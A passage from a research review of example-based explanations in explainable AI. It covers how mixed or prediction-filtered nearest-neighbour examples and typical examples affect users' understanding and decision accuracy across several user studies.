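A user who sees mixed predictions may doubt the model's prediction, which is partly justified in the loan example because the decision was close. The user may also doubt the examples. Hüllermeier expects that a user who can't see why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other. Doubting the examples would be the better response to the elephants among the neighbours of the camel photograph, since the network had identified the camel confidently and correctly. The loan officer could also look for a difference between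 the query case and the declined applicants that would justify treating them differently. The neighbours and their predictions don't show which response is right.

P01's situation shows why knowing the prediction matters. P01 was responding to a scenario in which the model's answer was unexpected, and had their own answer to compare with it. For P01, the different predictions that confused P26 and P05 were useful evidence. In a related distinction, *AIDE* (2024), which presents a method for choosing examples, gives three reasons for consulting them, all of which start from a prediction the user already has: interpreting a correct prediction, investigating a wrong one and clarifying an ambiguous one.

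The card selections fit this account only loosely. Participants chose similar examples in 25 of 46 selections (54%) when the goal concerned unexpected predictions and in 15 of 38 (39%) when it concerned trust. The two goals covered different mixes of tasks, so knowledge of the prediction may not explain the gap. For telling similar birds apart, participants chose similar examples in only 4 of 14 selections and counterfactual examples in the other 10.

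### How strong the evidence is

The EUCA study shows that some people find mixed predictions confusing, but Jin and colleagues don't report how many. The two confused participants they quote were discussing the same goal in the bird task. Three goals that belonged only to this task, including telling similar birds apart, were each selected 14 times, which suggests that about 14 of the 32 participants worked on it. The quotations therefore come from roughly one in seven of them. The study's participants were also volunteers from one metropolitan area, and they were imagining how they would use an AI system.

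Another limitation is that the researchers made the cards by hand and chose which predictions appeared beside the similar birds, so the study can't show how often a real bird recogniser would produce a mixed set. Jin and colleagues also noticed that a few participants chose a card for the particular features on it, even though the interviewers wanted opinions on the form of explanation. Similarly, P26 and P05 might have reacted differently to other birds. But they had been through a tutorial and could ask questions, which users of a real system often cannot do, so their confusion is hard to attribute to a lack of instruction.

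Jin and colleagues give the finding little prominence. They discuss it in the text of the original paper and propose typical examples as a possible solution. But the paper's summary table and the project's web page list a different weakness of similar examples, which is that they don't highlight the features a user should compare. The section on similar examples in *Invisible Users* doesn't mention the confusion either.

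Participants had related difficulties in another user study, reported in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022). The study used a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and some of the explanations were analogies, meaning other pairs of sentences offered for comparison. One participant said that the analogous pair helped them understand the model's reasoning. But they found it hard to judge what the model would predict when all the example pairs were dissimilar, because two sentences can differ in many ways that don't show what the model treats as similar. So even examples that all have the same outcome can leave people unsure of the prediction. Another participant said that the same pair of sentences got different ratings depending on the examples shown with it.

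Some participants in that study wanted more variety, and two asked for an example of each possible outcome with every question, from similar to dissimilar. This set would also be mixed, but each example would illustrate a different answer, and the user could judge which example the new pair most resembles.

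## What mixed examples do to people's decisions

Participants in the EUCA interviews found similar cases with different predictions confusing, but Jin and colleagues did not ask them to make decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. A user might be confused by a mixed set of examples and still decide well, or feel no confusion and follow a wrong prediction.

### Accuracy with two neighbours

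Chen and colleagues measured people's decisions in their study of the income and biography tasks. They recruited 26 people through Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company, and assigned half to each task. The group was unusually well prepared, with 73% holding graduate degrees and 42% considering themselves experts in machine learning.

Each participant practised on five cases with feedback and then judged 16 more cases alone. They then judged the same 16 again, thinking aloud, with the model's prediction on the screen. For eight of these cases, they also saw the two nearest training cases with their predictions and ground-truth labels. For the other eight, they saw a feature-based explanation, which indicates how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Because participants could see the model's prediction, they didn't have to infer it from the training cases,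 so the study tests what people do with a known prediction when the examples may not support it.

The two models were 80.8% and 75.4% accurate on test data, but the researchers deliberately included extra errors, so the model was right on only 10 of each participant's 16 cases.

| Who decided | Income | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
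| Participants with the model and a feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with the model and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When shown the neighbours, participants were more accurate than both the model and participants working alone. They could not have achieved this by copying the nearest neighbours' labels, which would have given 63% accuracy on the income task and 60% on the biographies. Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the gain over working alone had a p-value of 0.07 for income and 0.04 for biographies.

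The neighbours were also better than the feature-based explanations at limiting overreliance, which means following the model's prediction when it is wrong. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly in 34 of 78 decisions with neighbours and 16 of 78 with feature-based explanations, according to the study's published counts.

### When the model is right about only one neighbour

Those averages combine displays in which the model was right about both neighbours, one of them or neither. Chen and colleagues list how often each pattern occurred, split by whether the participant working alone, the model and the final decision were each right. Their counts are enough to calculate the accuracy for each pattern.

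| Task | Model right about | Decisions | Participants right alone | Model right | Participants right with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Both neighbours | 66 | 43 (65%) | 49 (74%) | 52 (79%) |
| Income | One neighbour | 25 | 15 (60%) | 16 (64%) | 11 (44%) |
| Income | Neither neighbour | 13 | 7 (54%) | 0 (0%) | 11 (85%) |
| Biography | Both neighbours | 60 | 36 (60%) | 44 (73%) | 44 (73%) |
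| Biography | One neighbour | 34 | 17 (50%) | 21 (62%) | 21 (62%) |
| Biography | Neither neighbour | 10 | 8 (80%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (90%) |

In both tasks, participants did worst when the model was right about one neighbour and wrong about the other. Across the two tasks, they made 22 more correct decisions with the model and neighbours than they had alone. Seventeen of these came from displays where the model was right about both neighbours and five from displays where it was wrong about both. On the 59 displays where it was right about one and wrong about the other, participants made 32 correct decisions alone and the same number with help.

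Harder cases could explain part of the dip. Participants working alone did somewhat worse on the cases with one right and one wrong neighbour than on those with two right neighbours, and so did the model. But difficulty can't explain why the number of correct decisions on the income task fell from 15 to 11, because the 25 cases were the same. Participants changed their answer in four of those cases, each time from a right answer to the model's wrong one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the drop could be due to chance.

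The 44% accuracy is also imprecise, because it comes from only 25 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 63%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each participant made several decisions.

### Mixed correctness is not the same as mixed predictions

Chen and colleagues call a display "mixed" when the model is right about one neighbour and wrong about the other. This differs from the mixed predictions that confused people in the EUCA study.

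With only two outcomes, as in the income task, a display with one correctly predicted and one wrongly predicted neighbour has either mixed predictions or mixed labels, but not both. A display that counts as mixed in the study may therefore show the same prediction twice.

Conversely, a display with two different predictions counts as right about both neighbours if each prediction is correct. The published counts don't separate these cases, so the 44% accuracy applies to displays with mixed correctness. Accuracy with mixed predictions could be higher or lower.

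The think-aloud recordings contain one direct observation about mixed predictions. Some participants suspected bias and discounted the model when it gave different predictions for two neighbours of different genders. The difference gave them information about the model, but their suspicion could have been wrong, since the two people might also have differed in other ways that mattered.

### A poor warning and weaker support

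When the model is right about one of two neighbours, the counts from Chen and colleagues give little evidence that the conflict makes people more cautious about the model's wrong predictions. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) explored the idea that conflicting neighbours could prompt such caution, using a heartbeat classifier. The next table combines the income and biography tasks.

| Prediction for the query case | Model right about | Participants right alone | Participants right with neighbours |
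|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both neighbours | 66 of 93 (71%) | 87 of 93 (94%) |
| Right | One neighbour | 22 of 37 (59%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Wrong | Both neighbours | 13 of 33 (39%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Wrong | One neighbour | 10 of 22 (45%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Wrong | Neither neighbour | 15 of 23 (65%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

When the model was wrong about the query case, participants did no better when they saw one mistake among the neighbours than when they saw none. They were right 23% of the time with one mistake and 27% with none, and both rates were lower than when they worked alone.

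Participants seemed less likely to accept correct advice when the model was wrong about one of the two neighbours. This comparison covers decisions where the participant had been wrong alone and the model was right. On the income task, participants accepted the correction in all 12 cases where the model was right about both neighbours, but in none of the six where it was right about only one. The difference was much smaller on the biography task, where they accepted nine of 15 corrections when the model was right about both neighbours and five of nine when it was right about one.

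Chen and colleagues found that most participants who had answered correctly on their own were eager to reject the model's prediction once they saw that it had been wrong about both neighbours. Rejecting it was the right choice in the study, because the prediction was wrong in all 23 such displays. This may be less reliable in ordinary use, where the model is wrong less often and could sometimes be right about a case despite being wrong about both neighbours.

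Participants may also have reached the right answer by following the neighbours' labels. Suppose the model predicts that a person and both neighbours earn more than $50,000, but the records show that neither neighbour does. Anyone who trusts the records over the model will answer "below", which is correct whenever the model is wrong about the query case. One participant, P1, described trusting the ground truth of the similar examples more than the AI's predictions. When one neighbour earns more than $50,000 and the other doesn't, the labels don't clearly favour either answer.

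### How participants dealt with the conflict

Chen and colleagues report that participants examined the examples more carefully when the model was wrong about only one neighbour. Participants compared each neighbour with the query case and considered whether the differences mattered. If the query case seemed closer to the neighbour whose label contradicted the model's prediction, they had a reason to override the model. Participant P30 found examples useful "in breaking ties", and P27 used them to narrow down which features to look at.

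This works if the participant can judge which similarities matter. In the biography task, participants could also learn something new from the text of an example. P22 first thought that a biography described a psychologist, but switched to "teacher" after learning from an example that an organisation mentioned in both texts was connected with teaching. Chen and colleagues suggest that such learning made people more willing to correct their own mistakes in this task, even when the neighbours had different labels. The income task gave only a few facts per person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, which may be why nobody there corrected a mistake when the model was right about only one neighbour.

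People with little knowledge of the task have less basis for choosing between conflicting neighbours. The five participants who were least accurate on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but they would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction. Chen and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that examples particularly help people with little knowledge. The gap suggests that these participants still rejected too many correct predictions.

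Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them make accurate decisions. Eleven preferred the feature-based explanations, ten preferred the examples, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations made more accurate decisions with the examples. A designer who relied only on interviews could therefore drop the more useful display.

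### Neighbours with predictions but no labels

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested a display closer to the one in the loan example. They recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications and paid them a small bonus for each correct decision. Participants had little experience with the task, rating their familiarity at 1.83 out of 5 on average.

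The researchers divided participants among six conditions. One group saw only the application. A second also saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its 83% accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw all of this plus a different kind of explanation each: similar examples, feature contributions, if-then rules or counterfactual cases. The example-based display showed the three nearest training cases and the model's prediction for each, and highlighted the features on which each case differed from the applicant.

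Participants practiced on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback. The model was right about five of these and wrong about three, the same 62.5% accuracy as in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Similar examples produced no detectable improvement in accuracy. Feature contributions and counterfactual cases showed some sign of helping (p = 0.035 and 0.015), but neither met the study's threshold of 0.01. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect on reliance, which Cau and Spano measured as agreement with the prediction. The odds of agreement were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high as when it was low.

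Cau and Spano expected that users might follow the most common prediction among the neighbours instead of studying each one. With three neighbours and two possible outcomes, there is always a majority, but it can contradict the stated prediction, as it does in the loan example. Cau and Spano do not report whether participants followed the majority, or whether they decided differently when the neighbours had mixed predictions.

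Splitting the results by how mixed the neighbours were would not show whether the mixture affected accuracy. Every participant judged the same eight applications, so the study contains only eight sets of neighbours. If accuracy were lower for the mixed sets, the cause could be the mixture or something else about those applications.

The missing labels may explain why examples helped less than in the study by Chen and colleagues. Cau and Spano's participants could see that the model had approved a similar applicant, but not whether that decision was right, so they could not tell whether the model had been wrong about all the neighbours. Seeing that pattern had prompted Chen's participants to override the model. The comments from Cau and Spano's participants fit this account. Eleven people called the examples easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications, while eleven said they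 lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. P73 said the explanation made deciding easy but was "not sure about their reliability".

The two studies also differ in their participants and setting. In Chen and colleagues' study, a moderator on a video call prompted quiet participants to explain their thinking, which probably made them examine the neighbours more closely than people who fill in an online form alone.

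### When every display is mixed

In a much larger study, *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about examples. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 decisions, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one of four kinds: the importance of each feature to the model, the contribution of each feature to the prediction, nearest neighbours or a counterfactual case.

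Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. In the reoffending task, which people felt they knew more about, feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations did. In the forest task, many explanations met none of these aims. The extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reached similar conclusions after three experiments with simpler and more complex models. Chen and colleagues summarise the 2021 result as showing that examples were worse than feature-based explanations at helping people rely on the model appropriately.

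The choice of examples may explain the conflict. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, and always showed one with the same prediction as the query case and one with a different prediction. Every display therefore had mixed predictions and an agreement rate of 50%.

If every explanation includes mixed examples, users can't tell from the mixture which predictions to doubt. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 2 has an approval probability above 99.9%. Under Wang and Yin's rule, this applicant would still get one approved and one declined example, as would the applicant with a probability of 55%. The declined example would have to be much less similar to the first applicant than to the second, but a user would notice this only by comparing the features.

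Users also could not see the model make a mistake, because the examples left out its errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that this removed a useful warning, and that the selected examples may not have been consistently similar to the query case. If so, participants would have found it harder to tell from the examples whether the prediction was wrong.

This explanation is reasonable but untested. The studies also differ in their tasks, models, participants and measures, and no experiment has compared the two selection rules on the same cases. Conflicting results are common in this field, and Haag's meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes findings on whether explanations improve decisions as inconsistent.

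### Similar images or stated probabilities

The same problem appears with more than two outcomes in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. They diagnosed each image first alone and then with one of four kinds of support.

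Two kinds gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, one from a neural network and the other from 511 people's earlier answers. The third gave the network's probability that the lesion was malignant. The fourth showed similar images with known diagnoses, which the researchers found by comparing embeddings from the same network.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's seven probabilities. The similar images did not improve accuracy, even though participants spent 16.5 seconds on average with them, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no support. Participants enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on, which suggests that they increasingly ignored them.

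The software retrieved the four closest images from each of the seven diagnostic classes, so whatever the network predicted, only four of the 28 images had a matching label. Participants couldn't infer a diagnosis by counting labels and had to compare the lesion with all seven groups by eye. Tschandl and colleagues similarly attribute the poor result to the effort of extrapolating a diagnosis from visual similarities.

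The images' failure to help can't be blamed on the mixture alone, because the probability of malignancy, a single clear number, didn't help either. People can know that a lesion is probably malignant without knowing which malignant condition it is. Participants had to choose a diagnosis, and the support that worked ranked the possible diagnoses. A fairer test of mixed images would show them beside the network's prediction and compare that display with one in which all the images had the predicted diagnosis.

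A clear answer can also make decisions worse when it is wrong. In a second experiment, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the network's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Ordinary probabilities had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5%, but the altered ones lowered it by 6.3%, and even experts were vulnerable. The researchers did not test similar images in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether comparing images would have protected anyone.

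### Language models as stand-ins for participants

To separate the effect of a mixed set from the difficulty of the case, many people would have to judge the same query cases with different neighbours, which would be expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) investigate whether language models could replace human participants in studies of explanations. One of their five tests adapts the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

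The researchers gave 14 language models five solved cases as practice, then 16 cases in each of 26 rounds. The models answered every case under three conditions: without advice, with a prediction and a feature-based explanation, and with a prediction and two nearest neighbours as examples. The researchers ranked the conditions by each model's average accuracy and compared that ranking with the human one. In the income results, people were most accurate with examples, less accurate without advice and least accurate with feature-based explanations.

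All 14 rankings correlated positively with the human ranking, but this is a weak test because, with three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Four models scored 1, which means they reproduced the human order. Nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring places, and the score is the same whichever two they swapped. One possible swap is between working alone and feature-based explanations, which were only half a percentage point apart in the human data and whose order may have been chance. The other puts working alone ahead of the examples, which would contradict the main human finding.

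The biography task was even less informative because the language models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues moved those results to an appendix.

The study can't show how mixed neighbours affect decisions, because it compares average accuracy across whole conditions. A researcher could extend the method by keeping a query case and its prediction fixed while replacing two agreeing neighbours with a mixed pair, and could easily repeat this for thousands of cases.

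Whether the result would apply to people is harder to establish. Kenny and colleagues explain when a language model should rank two displays as people would. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average accuracy with each display, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ the amounts by which the language model's accuracy differs from theirs. The ranking is certain to be the same if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

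Suppose people score 71% with examples and 61% without. A language model that scores 15 points higher than people in both conditions gets 86% and 76%, so it also does better with examples. If it instead scores 10 points higher with examples and 25 points higher without, it gets 81% and 86%, so it does better without examples.

Kenny and colleagues report that rankings are most reliable when the differences between people's results are large. Nobody knows how much people's results differ between mixed and unanimous neighbours, so nobody can check whether this condition is met. Kenny and colleagues also developed their argument for clearly distinct types of explanation, and two displays that differ only in one neighbour's outcome are a much less favourable comparison.

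Language models may also not have the difficulty that people have with mixed examples. A person can overlook a caption, mistake a neighbour's prediction for the answer to their own case or give up on a crowded screen, but a language model given the same information as labelled text may do none of these. Repeated answers from one model also may not vary as people's reactions do, such as the opposite reactions of P16 and P26 to the similar birds in the EUCA study. Simulated participants could help researchers choose which sets of neighbours to test, but measuring the confusion still requires people.

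## Showing only cases that match the model's prediction

A designer can prevent a mixed set by leaving out every case whose prediction differs from the query case's. The designer can either filter the results of the nearest-neighbour search or replace the neighbours with typical examples of the predicted class. Either way, a user who assumes that the query case has the same prediction as the examples will be right.

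### Filtering the neighbours

The filter adds a condition to the formula for similar examples:

$$\arg\min_{x_i \in S} \; d(x_i, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i) = f(x)$$

The software ranks the stored cases by distance, skips those with a different prediction from the query case, and stops when it has $k$.

In the loan example, the model approved the query applicant but declined three of the five neighbours, A, C and D. The filter drops those three, keeps B and E, and searches farther out for three more approved applicants. Suppose it skips two other declined applicants before finding F, G and H.

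| Applicant | Income, debt | Distance | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.3, 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| E | 6.5, 4.9 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| F | 6.4, 4.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| G | 6.8, 4.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| H | 5.9, 3.9 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

A loan officer who follows the nearest case or the majority now correctly concludes that the model approved the loan. But the examples' average distance from the query case has risen from 0.42 to 0.63, so they resemble it less. They also make the decision look more certain than it was, because the model gave all five a probability of at least 0.65 and gave the query applicant only 0.55. This bias is likely whenever the query case is very close to the decision boundary, since most cases with the same prediction will be farther away.

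The designer must also choose which outcome to match. If the filter compares only predictions, some of the remaining neighbours may have a different ground-truth label, like the patient in set A who was predicted to be diabetic but labelled healthy. An interface that shows both outcomes would then still reveal these mistakes, and seeing the model's mistakes helped people reject wrong predictions in the study by Chen and colleagues. If the filter requires both the prediction and the label to match, it removes every neighbour that the model got wrong.

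### Tests of whether the classes match

Hanawa and colleagues treat agreement as a minimum requirement for this kind of explanation. Their identical class test, described earlier, requires the closest training case to have the same label that the model predicts for the query case. A method that fails the test produces explanations such as "this image is a cat because a similar image was a dog". Hanawa and colleagues expect such explanations to make users think the model is making errors, even when it is right, and eventually ignore it. They base this expectation on earlier research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and did not test it on users.

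The method that did best on the test compares gradients instead of embeddings. A case's gradient describes how training would adjust the model's settings to fit that case better, and two cases count as similar if their gradients point in the same direction. The closest case by this measure passed the test 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.0% for Euclidean distance between embeddings.

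The mathematics suggests that this method is partly a filter. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the similarity of two cases is

$$R(z, z') = \cos(r, r') \, \cos(x, x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of the two cases, and $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities for one case, with 1 subtracted from the entry for its class. For the query case, that class is the model's prediction, and for a stored case it is the ground-truth label. With two classes, $r$ points in one of two opposite directions, so $\cos(r, r')$ is 1 if the classes match and −1 if they differ. If all the features are positive numbers, like income and debt, stored cases with a matching label get positive scores and the rest get negative ones, so the ranking puts all the matching cases first, as a filter on labels would. With more classes or a deep network the effect is weaker, but the method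 still uses the predicted class to choose the examples.

Matching the class does not guarantee a convincing example. Hanawa and colleagues also randomly merged the original classes into two large groups, trained models to predict the group, and checked whether the closest case came from the same original class. A frog would fail this test if it were used to explain why a model classed a cat as an animal. The gradient method passed 75.3% of the time, but the part that compares $r$ and $r'$ did no better than chance on its own. A filter on matching predictions would also let the frog through, because the model's prediction for it is also "animal".

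Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, propose a measure that gives credit for some opposing cases. They consider a model that has learned a rule, such as "all messages in French are spam". A French message labelled as spam follows the rule, and a French message labelled as legitimate breaks it. Their measure, called correctness, is the average share of examples that meet the rule's condition, whatever their label:

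$$\text{Cor}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t:\,c(t)} \left[ \frac{|\{e \in E(t) : c(e)\}|}{|E(t)|} \right]$$

In this formula, $c$ is the condition (being in French), $t$ is a query case that meets it and $E(t)$ is the set of examples shown for $t$.

Nematov and colleagues compared four methods on a spam classifier that had learned three such rules. Influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on the query case would change without a given training case, scored 0.80 for correctness with five examples. A variant that suppresses training cases that are hard for the model to fit scored only 0.30, because many of the cases it suppressed followed or broke the rule. In a test with images, however, the variant's examples were more similar to the query case (0.76 against 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1).

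These results are only indirect evidence against a same-prediction filter, since the variant removes hard cases rather than cases with the opposite prediction. A filter that replaced a legitimate French message with a French spam message would not change the correctness score, but the user would no longer see that the rule has exceptions.

### How filtered examples affect people's judgements

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested filtered neighbours on people without special expertise. Their k-NN classifier found the 20 training images closest to a query image and predicted the most common label among them. The interface then showed users only the first five of those images that had the predicted label, or fewer if there weren't five, so a close vote looked unanimous.

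Participants saw a photograph, the predicted label and a confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. One dataset was ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals, and the other contained 200 bird species. For each dataset, about 60 people also saw the filtered neighbours, and another 60 saw none.

| | No neighbours | Filtered neighbours |
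|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, birds | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Right predictions accepted, birds | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong predictions accepted, birds | 59% | 67% |

The 96% is derived from the published figures, given that right and wrong predictions were equally common. On the bird task, people who saw filtered neighbours were more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

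The group without neighbours judged the predictions of an ordinary neural network, so the two groups saw different images and different mistakes. This seriously weakens the comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it could have affected accuracy.

They also tested a classifier that compares images patch by patch. Its display also showed only examples from the predicted class, but it outlined the five patches in each example that best matched the query image. Users of this display rejected 53% of wrong bird predictions, compared with 33% for users of the filtered neighbours. Their overall accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 65.7% when the same examples appeared without outlines. Both classifiers mistook one photograph of a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the filtered neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the outlined patches rejected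 it. However, users who saw the outlines accepted only 86% of right predictions. Still, the results suggest that people can question a display of agreeing examples if they can see which parts of the images match.

A later experiment kept the number of examples the same and changed only which classes they came from. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, showed people either five images from the predicted bird species or one from each of the five most probable species. In a study with 60 users, accuracy was 54.6% with the single species and 64.6% with five. The researchers explain that the nearest images from the predicted species often look deceptively like the query image even when the prediction is wrong. (They also state that users in the 2022 study accepted 81.5% of wrong bird predictions, but that figure covers right and wrong predictions together.)

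This is better evidence that a single-class display can hurt, but the alternative display in this experiment always included five species. An unfiltered search might return five birds of one species or a mixture of two, so filtering ordinary neighbours could do less harm.

### Typical examples as a replacement

Jin and colleagues suggest a different solution to the confusion they observed in their interviews: showing typical examples of different predictions, which they argue are more "distinct and separable" than nearest neighbours. An indigo bunting near the boundary with finches may look much like a finch, but a typical indigo bunting shouldn't. P04 said that, when learning to identify birds, typical examples "made a category of each one", while similar examples had to be read one by one. Jin and colleagues say this may help, but they did not test whether it reduces confusion about the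 prediction.

Their definition and the algorithms they recommend can produce very different examples. Suppose five approved applicants have incomes that exceed their debts by 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 8.0. The formula given earlier would pick the applicant with 8.0, who is the most certain approval but is far from typical. The recommended algorithms, k-medoids and MMD-critic, choose cases that represent the whole group.

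#### k-medoids

The k-medoids method chooses $m$ cases, called medoids, so that the other members of the class are as close as possible to one of them. If $X_c$ is the set of cases in class $c$ and $M$ is the set of medoids, the method looks for

$$\min_{M \subset X_c,\; |M| = m} \; \sum_{x \in X_c} \; \min_{z \in M} d(x, z)$$

With one medoid, the method picks the applicant with 1.7, whose distances to the other four add up to 7.0. The total for the applicant with 8.0 is 25.3.

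Checking every possible set of medoids takes too long when there are many cases. *ProtoBandit* (2022) describes a standard shortcut called PAM. Its BUILD step adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the case that lowers the total distance most. Here it would add the applicant with 8.0 second, since nobody else is close to them. The SWAP step then tests replacing medoids with other cases and keeps any change that lowers the total.

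Medoids are real cases, so an interface can display them. But Poché and colleagues point out that designers usually select such examples without using the model, so the examples summarise the data rather than what the model has learned. To make the examples explain the model, a designer can measure distances between embeddings and group cases by prediction instead of by label.

#### MMD-critic

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, chooses a small set of cases whose distribution resembles that of the full data. It uses a kernel $k(x, x')$, a measure of similarity that is typically close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. For $m$ chosen cases $z$ and $n$ cases $x$ in the class, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

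$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)$$

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains the three terms. The first is the average similarity of the chosen cases to each other, the second is twice their average similarity to the data, and the third is the average similarity within the data. The algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the case that reduces the discrepancy most. The third term is the same whichever cases are chosen, so *TraNCE* (2025) writes the same goal as maximising that term minus the discrepancy.

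The first term discourages near-duplicates. If the males and females of a bird species look different and the list already includes a male, adding a second male increases the similarity among the chosen cases, while adding a female covers a missing part of the class.

MMD-critic also selects "criticisms", which are cases that the chosen examples represent poorly. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) gives the function used to find them, which for a finite dataset is

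$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} k(x, x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

The value is high for a case that resembles many cases in the data but few of the chosen examples. *SAMOSA* (2025) reports that participants in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues classified cases most accurately when they saw both typical examples and criticisms. A display with only typical examples would therefore leave out criticisms, which seem to be useful to people.

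Neither algorithm guarantees the separation that Jin and colleagues hope for. When applied to one class at a time, both look for cases that represent the class well, even if those cases also resemble another class. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) makes this criticism of MMD-critic and reports that it did significantly worse than other methods on tasks that involve comparing groups of documents. The paper's alternative rewards examples for differing from the other groups:

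$$\sum_g \left( -\text{MMD}^2(\bar{X}_g, X_g) + \lambda \, \text{MMD}^2(\bar{X}_g, X_{\neg g}) \right)$$

Here $\bar{X}_g$ are the examples for group $g$, $X_g$ is the rest of that group, $X_{\neg g}$ is everything outside it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. A designer who wants finches that are both typical and easy to tell apart from buntings needs a term like the second one.

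### An experiment with Kannada digits

Ford and Keane tested whether more typical examples help people who know nothing about the task. Their method, feature-guided neighbour selection, is the prototype-based one described earlier, and it works as follows:

1. For 1,000 training images of each digit, a technique called LIME alters parts of the image to find the patches of pixels that most affect the network's prediction.
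2. The method keeps patches that recur across images and discards those that have little effect on the network's confidence across the class, as measured by a second technique called SAGE.
3. It groups the remaining patches by shape into seven clusters, keeps the best patch from each and removes any that overlap heavily.
4. It builds the median-pixel prototype $P_c$ for digit $c$.
5. It scores the training images $N$ of the predicted digit and shows the three with the lowest scores.

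The score is

$$L(N) = \rho \sum_{i} \left\lVert M_i \odot (N - P_c) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The mask $M_i$ equals 1 inside patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies images pixel by pixel, and $\rho$ is a weight that Ford and Keane set to 1. The score therefore measures how far an image differs from the prototype inside the important patches.

This formula does not use the query image. If the method scores every training image of the predicted digit, as Ford and Keane describe in one passage, all queries with the same prediction get the same three examples. Elsewhere they say it re-ranks neighbours already retrieved for the query, so the examples could vary.

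Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers online and randomly assigned them to see either these examples or ordinary nearest neighbours. Each participant rated how correct 36 predictions were on a five-point scale. Half of the predictions were wrong, and all were for six digits that the network often confused.

| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
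| Rating of right predictions (higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of judgements that were correct | 65% | 70% |
| Share of judgements that were mistaken | 21% | 17% |
| Time per prediction | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The feature-guided examples made people more sceptical of wrong predictions without reducing their confidence in right ones. They had no detectable effect on trust, satisfaction or how helpful people found the explanations.

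The nearest neighbours in this experiment also came from the predicted class, so neither group saw a mixed set, and the study compares two ways of choosing examples that match the prediction. The result suggests that filtered neighbours can make the model's errors harder to notice. When the model mistakes one digit for another, the closest images of the predicted digit are likely to be unusual ones that happen to look like the query, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Typical images of the predicted digit make it easier to see that the query doesn't belong with them.

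The improvement was modest, and these images were unusually easy to compare. Ford and Keane note that the digits were clean and centred, and that their method may work less well on natural photographs.

### What users lose when the examples all agree

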